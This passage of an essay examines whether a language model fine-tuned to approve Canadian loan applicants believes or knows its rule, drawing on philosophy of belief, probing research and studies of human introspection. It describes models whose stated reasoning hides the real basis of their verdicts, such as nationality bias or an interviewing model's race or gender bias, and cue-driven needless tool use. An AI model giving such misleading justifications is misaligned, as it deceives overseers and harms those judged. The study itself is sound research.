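The evidence we have is mixed. Nationality affects what the model writes about retirement, job security and the size of a deficit, which is a wider influence than the rat's illness has on the rat. But all these remarks support the verdict, so they belong to a single project.

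Stich makes an exception that could apply to the loan model. Psychoanalysts hold that some beliefs are unconscious, and he allows that a state may be a belief if some mechanism is actively blocking access to it. The model's earlier training in polite conversation might be such a mechanism for nationality, but it is unlikely to be one for education or occupation, which the model also seldom cited.

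Stich's treatment of Hess's subjects gives less support to the view that the loan model believes its rule. Some of the men might have noticed the pupils if somebody had asked about them. Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief, whereas a question about a mother's maiden name brings up an old one. The loan model, too, might form its belief only when asked.

### If consciousness is in doubt

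Stich ends by asking why conscious access and integration go together. He suspects it isn't an accident but has no explanation. A later piece with the same title as his, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a case of conscious access without integration. Someone is disposed to judge consciously that a grammatical rule holds, and believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, but has no tendency to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If conscious access makes a state a belief, this person believes the rule and is being irrational, but if integration is required, the person doesn't really believe it.

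With language models, the more pressing possibility is the reverse, that a model can reason freely with information it isn't conscious of. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks whether a creature with no capacity for consciousness could believe or reason. If it couldn't, and the loan model isn't conscious, then the model believes neither that Canadians get approved nor that Paris is in France. That answer would leave out any difference in how the model handles the two pieces of information.

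Integration is therefore the more useful test here. It can vary from one piece of information to another within the same model, and experimenters can measure it without settling whether the model is conscious. Philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness can still interpret the results as evidence about Schwitzgebel's belief*, which leaves consciousness out.

But integration is a matter of degree, and people's beliefs aren't perfectly integrated. Stich himself notes that nobody draws every inference their beliefs allow. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that philosophers tend to overestimate the sophistication of the states people express in words and underestimate that of the states behind their unspoken reactions. Both kinds of state meet standards such as integration imperfectly, so they look like equally good candidates for belief. If that is right, step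 1 should require only as much integration as ordinary human beliefs have.

### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

Economists can learn which of two things a person thinks is more likely by offering a choice of bets. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model instead, where researchers can see and change everything. One reason they give is that a model interviewing job candidates might base its recommendations on race or gender but justify them in other ways, much as the loan model does with nationality.

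Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for an internal marker of truth, meaning something that labels a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A marker can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The usual tool for finding one is a probe, a small separate program that receives the model's internal activity, but not the prompt, and predicts whether the sentence is true.

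**Accuracy.** The marker should usually be right where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

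The markers for related sentences should be coherent. A marker fails if it labels "the cup is to the right of the dog" true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" false. But coherence isn't enough, because a marker could be coherent and track some other property, such as what most Westerners believe.

**Uniformity.** The model should represent truth the same way whatever the subject. Researchers look for a direction in the space of a model's internal activity along which true sentences differ from false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Friedman and Duede describe later work that found two directions, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

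**Use.** The marker should affect what the model writes, in the way a belief would. Suppose an experimenter changes the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If the model still says to take the umbrella to keep dry, the marker fails this test, because the probe has found information that the model isn't using.

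In the loan model, a probe could easily detect an applicant's nationality, but a representation of "Canadian" isn't a representation of the claim that the bank approves Canadians. To find a belief in that claim that meets these requirements, an experimenter would first need a probe that reliably detects whether the model represents claims as true on many other subjects. She could then check whether training had made the model represent "the bank approves Canadians" as true, and whether reversing that change stopped the approvals. If the approvals continued, the model might represent the claim as true, but that representation wouldn't be what makes it approve Canadians.

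Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs, because beliefs also have to guide behaviour in a stable way. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the case for belief, since a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest in reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes.

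The loan model looks very stable by comparison, but all 2,000 of its test applications followed the same template. Treating the model as separate agents wouldn't make its preference temporary either, because training stored the preference in the weights, which every conversation shares.

### Acceptance and fragments

A caterer may doubt that all eighty guests will come and still cook for eighty. Philosophers say she accepts that eighty will come, meaning she treats the claim as good enough to act on, whether or not she believes it. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes can't tell acceptance from belief. Like a belief, an accepted claim can guide behaviour, fit with other claims and appear across many subjects, so it could do well on the four requirements.

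They suggest telling belief and acceptance apart by changing the circumstances. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. The caterer might stop cooking for eighty if the ingredients became very expensive, without learning anything new about the guests.

The loan model might likewise accept, for the purposes of its job, that Canadians are good risks. An experimenter could test this by raising the cost of a default without giving the model any information about who defaults. If its preference for Canadians then weakened, that would suggest acceptance, whereas weakening only when the model was given repayment figures would suggest belief. If neither the higher cost nor the figures changed the preference, it would look more like the rat's aversion.

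Friedman and Duede also argue that probes can't distinguish a single belief from a set of fragments, each available only in certain contexts. For example, a woman may greet her neighbour by name whenever they meet on the stairs but be unable to recall the name when she has to write on a form who lives next door. On a fragmented view of belief, we can't say what she believes about the name without specifying which task she is doing.

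This is probably the best reply to the argument from isolation, because on this view a belief need not be available for every purpose. When it judges applications, the loan model could believe that Canadians get approved, while lacking that belief elsewhere. In the function-guessing experiment, GPT-4o could have a belief about the swapping rule that is available when it answers immediately but not when it writes out its reasoning.

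However, if a fragment can be as small as one response to one stimulus, then the rat believes that its food is poisonous after all, and a thermostat may believe that the room is cold. To avoid this, a defender of fragments could require some flexibility within each fragment. The woman on the stairs can use her neighbour's name to greet him, to warn him about a loose step or to pretend that she has mistaken him for someone else. It is unknown whether the loan model is comparably flexible when it judges loans.

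### Facts that a model has learned but can't reason with

Some experiments measure integration directly, by teaching a model new facts and checking whether it can draw simple conclusions from them. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on texts about fictional celebrities, such as Valerie Archer, an oceanographer who discovered the underwater city of Poseidon's Cove. For some celebrities, the texts always gave the name before the description. When the researchers later gave the description and asked for the name, the model never answered correctly without reasoning, even with 16 attempts. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

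Chaudhry and colleagues also taught the model facts about categories with invented names. The facts had the same structure as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Here too the model had trouble drawing conclusions, such as the equivalent of "dogs are warm-blooded". It did much better when the researchers put all the training texts in the prompt. So it could make the inference, but had trouble making it from facts stored in its weights.

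The researchers then trained the model to think at length before answering. They first gave it a few examples of reasoning that recalls relevant facts and checks guesses against them, then rewarded correct answers. After this training, the model combined pairs of facts about as well as it did when the texts were in its prompt. It could also do this with a second group of categories that this training hadn't covered.

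Reversals improved much less. In one example, the model had to name the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through the celebrities one at a time, recalling that one was an architect and another raced hoverboards, and rejected each. This works only if the model thinks of the right name and recalls the description correctly, and the model's success rate on a single attempt remained low. The researchers compared it with models that answered without written reasoning, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the training and how much came simply from writing out reasoning.

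People search in the same way. Someone who knows all her friends' birthdays may have to run through them to find out who was born on 3 March. We would still say she believes Tom was born then, so failing to reverse a fact is only weak evidence against belief. Failing to combine two facts is stronger evidence, but thinking largely repaired that failure. A fact that looks isolated in a model's immediate answers may become available once the model writes it down.

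Writing the fact down was closer to remembering a maiden name than to forming a new belief, because the model recalled descriptions it had already learned. A defender of Stich could compare it to asking Hess's subjects about the pupils, which would have created a new belief, but those men would probably have had to look at the photographs again.

The loan model starts from a worse position than Gemini, which had read its facts as sentences and so could recall them in words. The loan model learned from scores alone and never read or wrote a sentence stating its rule, so it had no chance to reason from one.

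### Questions for the loan model

The question about the queue of 300 Canadians and 200 Americans would test whether the loan model can predict approval rates. A reversed question would tell the model that the bank has approved someone and ask whether that person is more likely to be Canadian or American. Because the model always went from nationality to verdict in training, a correct answer would show some flexibility. But a wrong answer would show little, since people who know a friend's birthday can also fail to name the friend when given the date.

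Asking the model for advice would be more revealing. Suppose a man and a woman each have Canadian and American passports and can enter only one nationality on the form. He wants the loan, but she needs a letter of refusal to qualify for a hardship grant. If the model has a belief about the bank, it should tell him to put "Canadian" and her to put "American". If it only favours the word "Canadian", it will probably give both of them the same advice. A belief can lead to different actions depending on what people want, just as a belief about poison can lead someone to avoid it or to swallow it.

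An experimenter could also adapt Stich's example about Chomsky. She could tell the model that the manager has to file a report if the bank favours one nationality, then ask whether the manager has to file one.

Three comparisons would make the answers easier to interpret:

- **An untrained copy that has the rule in its prompt.** Qwen is a small model, and if it can't answer these questions even when it can read the rule, the trained model's failure would say nothing about isolation.
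- **The model trained on reversed labels.** Its answers should be the opposite of the original's. If both versions recommend "Canadian" to the man who wants the loan, the advice doesn't come from the rule they learned.
- **A model trained on the occupation rule.** It has no obvious reason to avoid the subject, so its answers would help to show whether politeness is getting in the way.

The results would favour belief if both trained models gave the right advice to both passport holders, predicted the approval rates and drew the conclusion about the report. Step 2 of the argument from isolation would then be false. If the models answered only the questions about loans correctly, that would suggest a fragment of the kind Friedman and Duede describe.

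The models might also succeed only by inventing a few applicants, judging them and noticing which ones they approved. Similarly, someone who has forgotten her PIN can sometimes still type it and relearn the digits by watching her fingers. A belief formed this way couldn't explain the models' earlier approvals.

If the trained models failed and the copy with the rule in its prompt succeeded, the argument from isolation would be hard to reject. The loan model would have information about which applicants to approve, but it could reason with that information about as little as a speaker can reason with the rules of her grammar.

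## Whether knowledge needs belief, confidence or a reason

On the standard account, a person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and she is justified in believing it. Many philosophers add a further condition to exclude beliefs that are true only by luck. Most philosophers would therefore find it contradictory to say that the loan model knows which applicants get approved but has no belief about it. But some have argued that a person can know something without believing it, and others that she can know it without being able to give a reason.

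### The unconfident examinee

In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a student, Jean, who is certain he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, he thinks he is guessing, yet many of his answers are right. Radford held that Jean didn't believe the date but did know it, because he had once learned it and was remembering it.

Few philosophers agreed with Radford. David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge. Radford suspected that his colleagues disagreed because they had learned the standard account with too few examples. If so, people without philosophical training might agree with him.

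Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave short stories to passers-by on a university campus. Each person read one story and was asked either whether the character knew a certain fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version. In one story, Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend on the day of a test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, she panics, decides that she will have to guess, and writes "1603", which is correct. Of those asked about knowledge, 87% said that Kate knew the date, but only 37% of those asked about belief said that she believed it.

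In four other stories, too, more people attributed knowledge than belief. One was about a professor who has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as her other students but keeps treating them as less intelligent. 63% said she knew they were equally capable, and 23% said she believed it. Across all five stories, the figures were 77% for knowledge and 41% for belief, though the gap was not statistically significant in two of them, about an absent-minded driver and a self-deceived husband.

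In another version Kate writes "1613", which is wrong, so nobody could credit her with knowledge, and still only 27% said she believed it. This suggests that people weren't avoiding "believes" only because "knows" is a stronger word for the same thing. Another result was less favourable to the idea of knowledge without belief. When asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77% said yes, and "think" is the everyday word for believing. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that people took "thought" to mean "guessed".

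They explain the results with Ryle's contrast between knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency. Kate has the capacity, but panic disrupts the tendency. The loan model is almost her opposite, because it follows its rule very consistently but nobody has seen it give the rule as an answer. So Radford's case gives little support to the claim that the loan model knows without believing.

GPT-4o's performance in the function-guessing experiment is closer to Kate's, because GPT-4o can give the right answer immediately but presents it as a guess in its written reasoning. But Kate has no confidence when she writes the right date, while GPT-4o's next-token probabilities favor one answer most strongly when its immediate answer is right.

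### A belief hidden by panic

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, reply that Kate does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. They distinguish consciously endorsing a thought from having information available to the mind. Sleeping people still believe that 7 + 5 = 12, and knowledge requires belief only in the second, dispositional sense. Kate stored the date when she studied, it evidently guided what she wrote, and she will probably recall it once she calms down. Her panic masks the belief, as packing can stop a fragile glass from breaking when something hits it.

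Rose and Schaffer first strengthened the evidence against their own view by asking the same people whether Kate knew the date and whether she believed it. Just over half said that she knew it but didn't believe it. Rose and Schaffer then asked instead whether she still believed it, explaining that this only meant having the date stored in her mind, whether or not she could recall it. With that wording, 61% said that she both knew and believed it.

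That wording nearly supplies the answer, and Rose and Schaffer accept that it might give "believe" a new meaning. A subtler version kept the original question but added Dave, who had studied as hard as Kate and was sleeping through the exam. Participants first considered whether Dave believed the date, and 83% said he did. When they then considered Kate, 47% said she both knew and believed it, and only 19% still said she knew it without believing it. Adding Dave changed nothing about Kate, so it probably changed how participants understood "believe".

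The professor didn't fit this explanation, because her conflict is permanent, with no panic to wear off. Rose and Schaffer suspected that people's disapproval of her prejudice was affecting their answers, so they replaced her with a harmlessly absent-minded professor, who thinks on reflection that it is Saturday but behaves as if it were Wednesday. The answers were divided, and the largest group, 37%, said that he neither knew nor believed it was Saturday.

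These surveys of how people use "know" and "believe" suggest that "believe" has a demanding use and an undemanding one. *God Knows (but Does God Believe?)* (2013) reports four further studies and concludes that philosophers shouldn't simply assume that knowledge requires belief. If belief is just stored information, knowledge does require it, but that requirement rules out very little. The men in Hess's experiment stored information about the size of the woman's pupils, but Stich had good reasons to deny that they believed anything about it. A trained model stores information about its training in the same undemanding sense.

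The idea of a mask is more useful because a mask can be removed. If the loan model's silence is like Kate's panic, the model should state the rule in some other circumstances without being taught anything new. For GPT-4o, the mask would be the written reasoning. GPT-4o does better when it answers immediately, which fits Rose and Schaffer's account fairly well, but a narrow copying habit that the reasoning interrupts would also explain this.

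### A reliable process or a reason within reach

Kate also has a good source for her date, since she learned it by studying. It is less clear what could justify a belief that simply appears, or a rule that a model learned from scores. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process formed it. On this view, a child with good eyesight who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that it is there, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable. Internalists reply that the believer needs a reason that she could find by reflection and offer in support.

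Philosophers test the two views on three well-known examples. One is the chicken-sexer, who sorts chicks by sex almost without error but can't say how he does it, though real chicken-sexers can explain more. In one version of the story, he thinks he goes by sight but actually goes by smell. The case is meant to show that a person can know that a chick is male without having access to the grounds for his judgement, or even while he is wrong about them. An internalist can answer that he does have a reason, because farmers have checked his work and he knows that he is usually right.

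Norman, a character in a 1980 thought experiment by Laurence BonJour, has no such record. He is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the idea that clairvoyance exists or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman was irrational to accept this, because from Norman's point of view it is an accident that the belief is true. If BonJour is right, a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief.

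Keith Lehrer gave an example in 1990 to show that having correct information isn't enough for knowledge. Without telling Mr Truetemp, a surgeon implants a device in his head that measures the temperature accurately and makes him think of the result. Truetemp accepts, without reflection, that it is 104 degrees. He has never checked these thoughts against a thermometer and has no idea why they come to him. Lehrer argues that Truetemp doesn't know that it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea whether the information is correct.

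Reliabilists have several answers:

- **Norman has a reason for doubt.** Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would have noticed signs of it before. His failure to do so undermines the justification that a reliable process would otherwise have given him.
- **The process needs the right history.** Jack Lyons, in 2009, required that beliefs which don't rest on other beliefs come from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints. A device that a surgeon installs overnight doesn't qualify.
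- **The verdict about Norman is a prejudice.** Goldman later suggested that people compare a process with a mental list of good and bad ones, and clairvoyance resembles the bad ones. This explains why Norman seems unjustified without conceding that he would be if his power were real.

In *Internalism and Irrationality*, Wallis objects that BonJour's argument relies on separating a person's own perspective from his psychological processes, which is harder than it looks.

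The first two answers keep reliabilism but add a condition to it. On Goldman's answer, a reliable process justifies a belief only if the believer has no good reason for doubt. The reasons available to the believer therefore matter, but only because they can prevent a belief from being justified. On Lyons's answer, justification depends on the history of the process as well as its success rate. Both conditions matter for the loan model.

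### What the loan model is reliable about

Whether a process is reliable depends on what it is used to judge. The loan model's recommendations almost always match the labels, so a reliabilist would call the model highly reliable about which label an application has. The general claim that Canadian applications get the label "approve" is a single claim with no success rate, so a reliabilist would look instead at the training that produced it. The training also did well, since it taught the model the reversed rule and nearly all the others too.

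Its judgements about repayment are another matter. Suppose that Canadians and Americans each make up half the applicants and that a share *r* of each group would repay. If the model approves every Canadian, its approvals are right about repayment for a share *r* of the Canadians. If it rejects every American, its rejections are right for a share 1 − *r* of the Americans. Its overall accuracy is then

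*r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2,

whatever *r* is. If 90% of people repay, the model does no better than a coin, while a clerk who approved everyone would be right nine times out of ten.

A less extreme version of this happens when a bank trains a model on labels that misrecord what borrowers did. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a lending model trained on labels that are biased for one group. The model's predicted probabilities match the labels, but for that group they get further from the true outcomes as the bias grows. Checking the model only against more of the same labels would not reveal this error.

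The model's reliability also depends on its environment. In a country where 95% of Canadians repaid their loans and only 20% of Americans did, the same model would be right about repayment 87.5% of the time. A reliabilist who looked only at the success rate would have to call its judgements there justified. But repayments had no influence on its training, so this success would be a coincidence. A condition like Lyons's, which is about how the process developed, could therefore keep the judgements from counting as justified.

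Internalists would be less willing to say that the model knows, even about the labels. It was trained with scores, much as the chicken-sexer is trained with farmers' corrections. But he remembers having been right, and nothing suggests that the model can recall its scores. In that respect it is more like Truetemp, who is accurate because of something another person did without his knowledge.

Unlike Truetemp, the model gives reasons. They are more like those of the chicken-sexer who thinks he uses his eyes, because they have little to do with what makes the verdicts match the labels. They don't support the verdicts very well either, since the model cited the same $1,090 deficit when approving one application and rejecting another. A clerk who saw both analyses would have the kind of reason for doubt that Goldman thought Norman had. The model judged each application separately, so it never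 saw both.

Some philosophers would deny that the model's success is about loans at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) pointed out that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, the loan model might at most know that "approve" is the word to write after an application containing "Canadian". Shanahan was writing about simple question-answering systems, which he thought could not check their words against anything outside them. Training did compare the loan model's words with something outside them, but only with the labels, which is another reason not to credit the model with knowing anything about creditworthiness.

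### A cue that stops being reliable

In the loan experiment, the labels followed nationality in both the training and test applications, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a learned regularity no longer holds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, and let it search the web or run Python code. They added a cue to every factual question, such as a line naming a web index as the source. The cue had no bearing on whether a question needed a search, but in training it appeared only on questions for which searching was useful.

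Then they added the web-index line to a set of school-level math word problems that the model hadn't trained on. The model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the line and 0.9% without it, an increase of 39.2 percentage points. For a model trained without the line, the increase was only 1.4 points. The needless searches barely lowered the first model's accuracy, which was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, so anyone checking only the answers could easily have missed the searches.

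The association didn't form in every condition. Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming, such as the heading of a Python notebook, to the mathematics problems in training, but these cues had little effect when tested on factual questions. The model had barely improved at mathematics, whereas it had become much better at the factual questions. Programming cues also had little effect when they appeared on the factual questions in training, so the cue apparently had to suggest searching as well. With another cue, the habit appeared when at least 80% of the marked training questions were factual and largely disappeared at 70% or below. Yang and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so the exact thresholds may not replicate.

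During training, the rule "questions with this line call for a search" was true, and the model's habit fitted it. The rule was false for the marked mathematics problems, so nobody could know it there, though the model hadn't changed. The claim "in training, questions with this line called for a search" remained true. A person can keep believing this claim about the past and drop the general rule when circumstances change. The model's habit doesn't distinguish between the two, so it is hard to say which of them the model ever knew.

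Reliabilists have to say in which circumstances a method must succeed to count as reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, or success across all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, or success in situations closely linked to the one in question. The search habit is locally reliable on marked factual questions but does badly across marked questions in general. Christensen's *Three Questions about Leplin's Reliabilism* discusses another definition, on which a reliable method wouldn't produce false beliefs "in normal conditions". For an animal's eyesight, normal conditions might be those in which its ancestors lived. They are less obvious for a model that developers train in one setting and use in another. If the training data count as normal, the loan model is reliable about labels almost by definition, and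 a bank that changed its policy couldn't learn from this that the labels might now be wrong.

Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated needless searches, without losing accuracy, by having a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary and deducting points for those that weren't. The loan model's scores included no comparable penalty.

### Five definitions turned into tests

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and described how one might test a language model against each. They count a model as believing a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. By that standard, GPT-4o believes that the answer is 12 whenever it puts nearly all its probability on 12, even if it would write a different answer after reasoning.

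The table applies the five definitions to the claim that Canadian applications get the label "approve".

| What knowledge is | How to test a model | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs | Check its confidence in the claim, in what follows from it and in anything that contradicts it | Untested |
| Justified true belief | Check its confidence, then look for training text that states the claim or sound reasoning that supports it | Nothing so far: it trained on scores, and its reasoning never argues for the claim |
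| A basic state that can't be broken down into belief and other parts | See whether the claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No usable test |
| True belief that comes from aiming at the truth | Show that the model relies on data that it can tell are reliable | Unclear: training rewarded agreement with the labels |
| Belief that leads to correct predictions | Check its confidence in the claim and in relevant consequences, allowing some errors | Its recommendations are promising, but the consequences are untested |

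Fierro and colleagues tried some of these tests on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, using the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals don't lay eggs, which would mean that platypuses aren't mammals, so it failed the strict test of coherence. It passed the more tolerant test of useful prediction, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. It also passed the test of justification, by correctly explaining, step by step, why platypuses count as mammals.

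The loan experiment shows a weakness in that test of justification. A model's analysis of a Canadian applicant could pass a step-by-step check even though the model would have argued the opposite for an American with the same finances. Fierro and colleagues say the steps need checking, but the test should also check whether the model would have defended the opposite conclusion just as readily.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a little over a third computer scientists, whom they reached through mailing lists and personal contacts. The definition about aiming at the truth was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% in favour, and 57% of the computer scientists also favoured it. It is also among the hardest to test, since Fierro and colleagues think it is an open question what would count as aiming at the truth in a language model. Philosophers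 were divided over justified true belief, with 47% for it and 34% against. Most of them (60%) rejected the definition based on useful predictions, although it is close to how researchers usually test models.

In the survey, 54% of the philosophers said that language models did not have knowledge at the time, and 11% said that they did. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% saying yes. More people thought that language models could have knowledge in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. The respondents were a small group of volunteers judging the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. The question was also about language models in general, so someone could answer yes because a model knows the capital of France and still doubt that the loan model knows anything about Canadians.

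## What people and models can report about rules they have learned

Nobody has yet asked the loan model what it bases its recommendations on. Psychologists have asked people similar questions since the 1960s, and people often answer incorrectly, even about choices they made a moment earlier. These errors may be a precedent for a model that follows a rule without knowing it, though psychologists disagree about what the errors show.

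### Letter strings from a hidden grammar

In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters in what they thought was a memory test. He had generated the strings with an artificial grammar, which works like a small railway map where each stretch of track adds a letter, and a string is correct only if some route through the map spells it. One such grammar produces VTVTM and XXRVTM. Reber waited until people had memorised the strings to tell them that the strings followed rules, then asked them to sort new strings into correct and incorrect ones.

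People typically score 70–80% on this test, against 50% for guessing, according to Emory University's *Short-Term Memory*, a teaching page where students can take it. Yet they usually can't say what the rules are. Reber concluded that people had learned the grammar implicitly, without being aware of what they had learned.

People's reports of their confidence seem to support him. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, cites a small experiment in which people got 65% of the answers they said were literally guesses right. They resemble Radford's examinee, who remembers dates while thinking he is making them up.

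But people can usually describe some of what they have learned. In one of Reber's studies, people who had done the sorting wrote instructions for newcomers. The newcomers sorted better than chance but worse than the writers, so the instructions evidently contained part of what the writers knew.

### What makes a question fair

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and found it unconvincing. They objected that people may be aware of more than they can show when answering the experimenter's question, and set two requirements for a fair test of awareness.

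The information criterion requires experimenters to ask about whatever actually guides a person's performance. Suppose a woman never learns the grammar but notices that, in the strings she saw, T often follows V and X never does. She can sort new strings fairly well by looking for familiar pairs. If the experimenter asks her for the rules of the grammar, she can't give any, but that doesn't show she is unaware of what she is using to sort the strings.

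The sensitivity criterion requires the test to detect all the relevant knowledge that the person is aware of. An open request to describe the rules does this badly, because people leave out what they are unsure of or think too trivial to mention. They also have no string in front of them to remind them of what they know, as they do when sorting strings.

More sensitive tests reveal knowledge that people leave out when they describe the rules freely. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, tested whether people recognised pairs of letters from the strings, and what they recognised was enough to explain how well they sorted. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, had people judge isolated parts of strings. Those judgements were also enough to explain the sorting, although people's free descriptions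 of the rules left this knowledge out.

A person who can't state the rule may therefore still know it and need a better question, or she may go by something else that she could state. The second possibility doesn't support crediting people with hidden knowledge of the grammar, because it implies that they never learned the grammar.

The loan experiment meets the information criterion better than the sensitivity criterion. Nationality plainly guides the model's recommendations, but checking whether its stated reasoning mentions nationality is an even less sensitive test than an open question, because the model is never asked what it bases its recommendations on.

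Reber's grammars are also more complex than the loan rule. Experimenters choose grammars that people can't easily work out, whereas a child could state the loan rule. A better human comparison would be a case in which people miss a simple cause.

### The stockings on the right

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several cases in which people did not report what had influenced their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Another 378 people, who judged four different nightgowns, also favoured the right. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

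In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for instance, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

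More students reported an influence when asked about it directly, but their reports were still inaccurate. About a third agreed that the word pairs had probably influenced them. For some answers, no student reported an influence even though the word pairs had one. For others, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the word pairs could have affected. Similarly, 55% of people who watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect.

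Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what tends to influence what. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment expected much the same influences as the participants reported, including the wrong ones. If participants could observe the causes of their own choices, their explanations would probably have been more accurate than the outsiders' guesses.

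Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that other things may have influenced them more. It is also hard to tell from group averages what influenced any one person. If 10% of students would have named Tide anyway, then about half of those who named it after the cue would have done so without it, and they were right to deny its influence. Experimenters can learn more about individual cases with a language model, because they can rerun a single case with one word changed.

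Choice-blindness experiments avoid part of this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter sometimes handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph before asking. People noticed about 13% of the switches at the time. Including people who later said they had suspected something raises the figure to about a quarter.

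People who missed a switch explained the choice they hadn't made with about as much confidence and detail as their real choices. Some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, so those features can't have led to their original choice. The experiments don't show that people also make up reasons for their real choices. But since the two kinds of explanation sound alike, fluency and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is true, whether it comes from a person or from the loan model.

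### Why thinking about stockings doesn't help

People are much better at saying what they believe than what caused them to believe it. The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested a reason in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers armies, treaties and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one. She doesn't need to examine her own mind.

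Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). In his view, a person can normally say what she believes by making up her mind about the matter, because her conclusion is her belief. He contrasts this with a patient whose analyst persuades her that she believes her brother betrayed her. When she thinks about what her brother did, she finds no betrayal. She may be right that she has the belief, but she knows about it only in the way she might know about someone else's belief.

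This method reveals a belief but not its causes. A woman asked why she expects a war will again think about armies and treaties, and will mention whatever makes war seem likely. If she expects one because her father always did, thinking about armies won't reveal that. Similarly, a shopper can decide which stockings she thinks are best by looking at them. When she looks again to find out why, she sees the knit and the weave. Position isn't a feature of a stocking's quality, so she won't discover this way if it influenced her choice.

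*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) uses a related distinction to defend introspection against the stocking study. It argues that people who think the study discredits introspection expect it to reveal the causes of a decision, when its proper target is the process of deciding. On this view, the shoppers may have been right about how their thinking went and wrong only about what caused it. This defense is of little help to a bank that wants to know whether nationality affects its loans, because that is a question about causes.

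The distinction also applies to the claims that the loan model might know. If it has learned that Canadian applications get the label "approve", it could answer a question about that by considering the bank's practice, without examining itself. It could also answer a question about repayment by considering borrowers. But a question about what it bases its own recommendations on is about what causes them, and it can't answer that by considering an applicant's income.

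### Asking models for the rule

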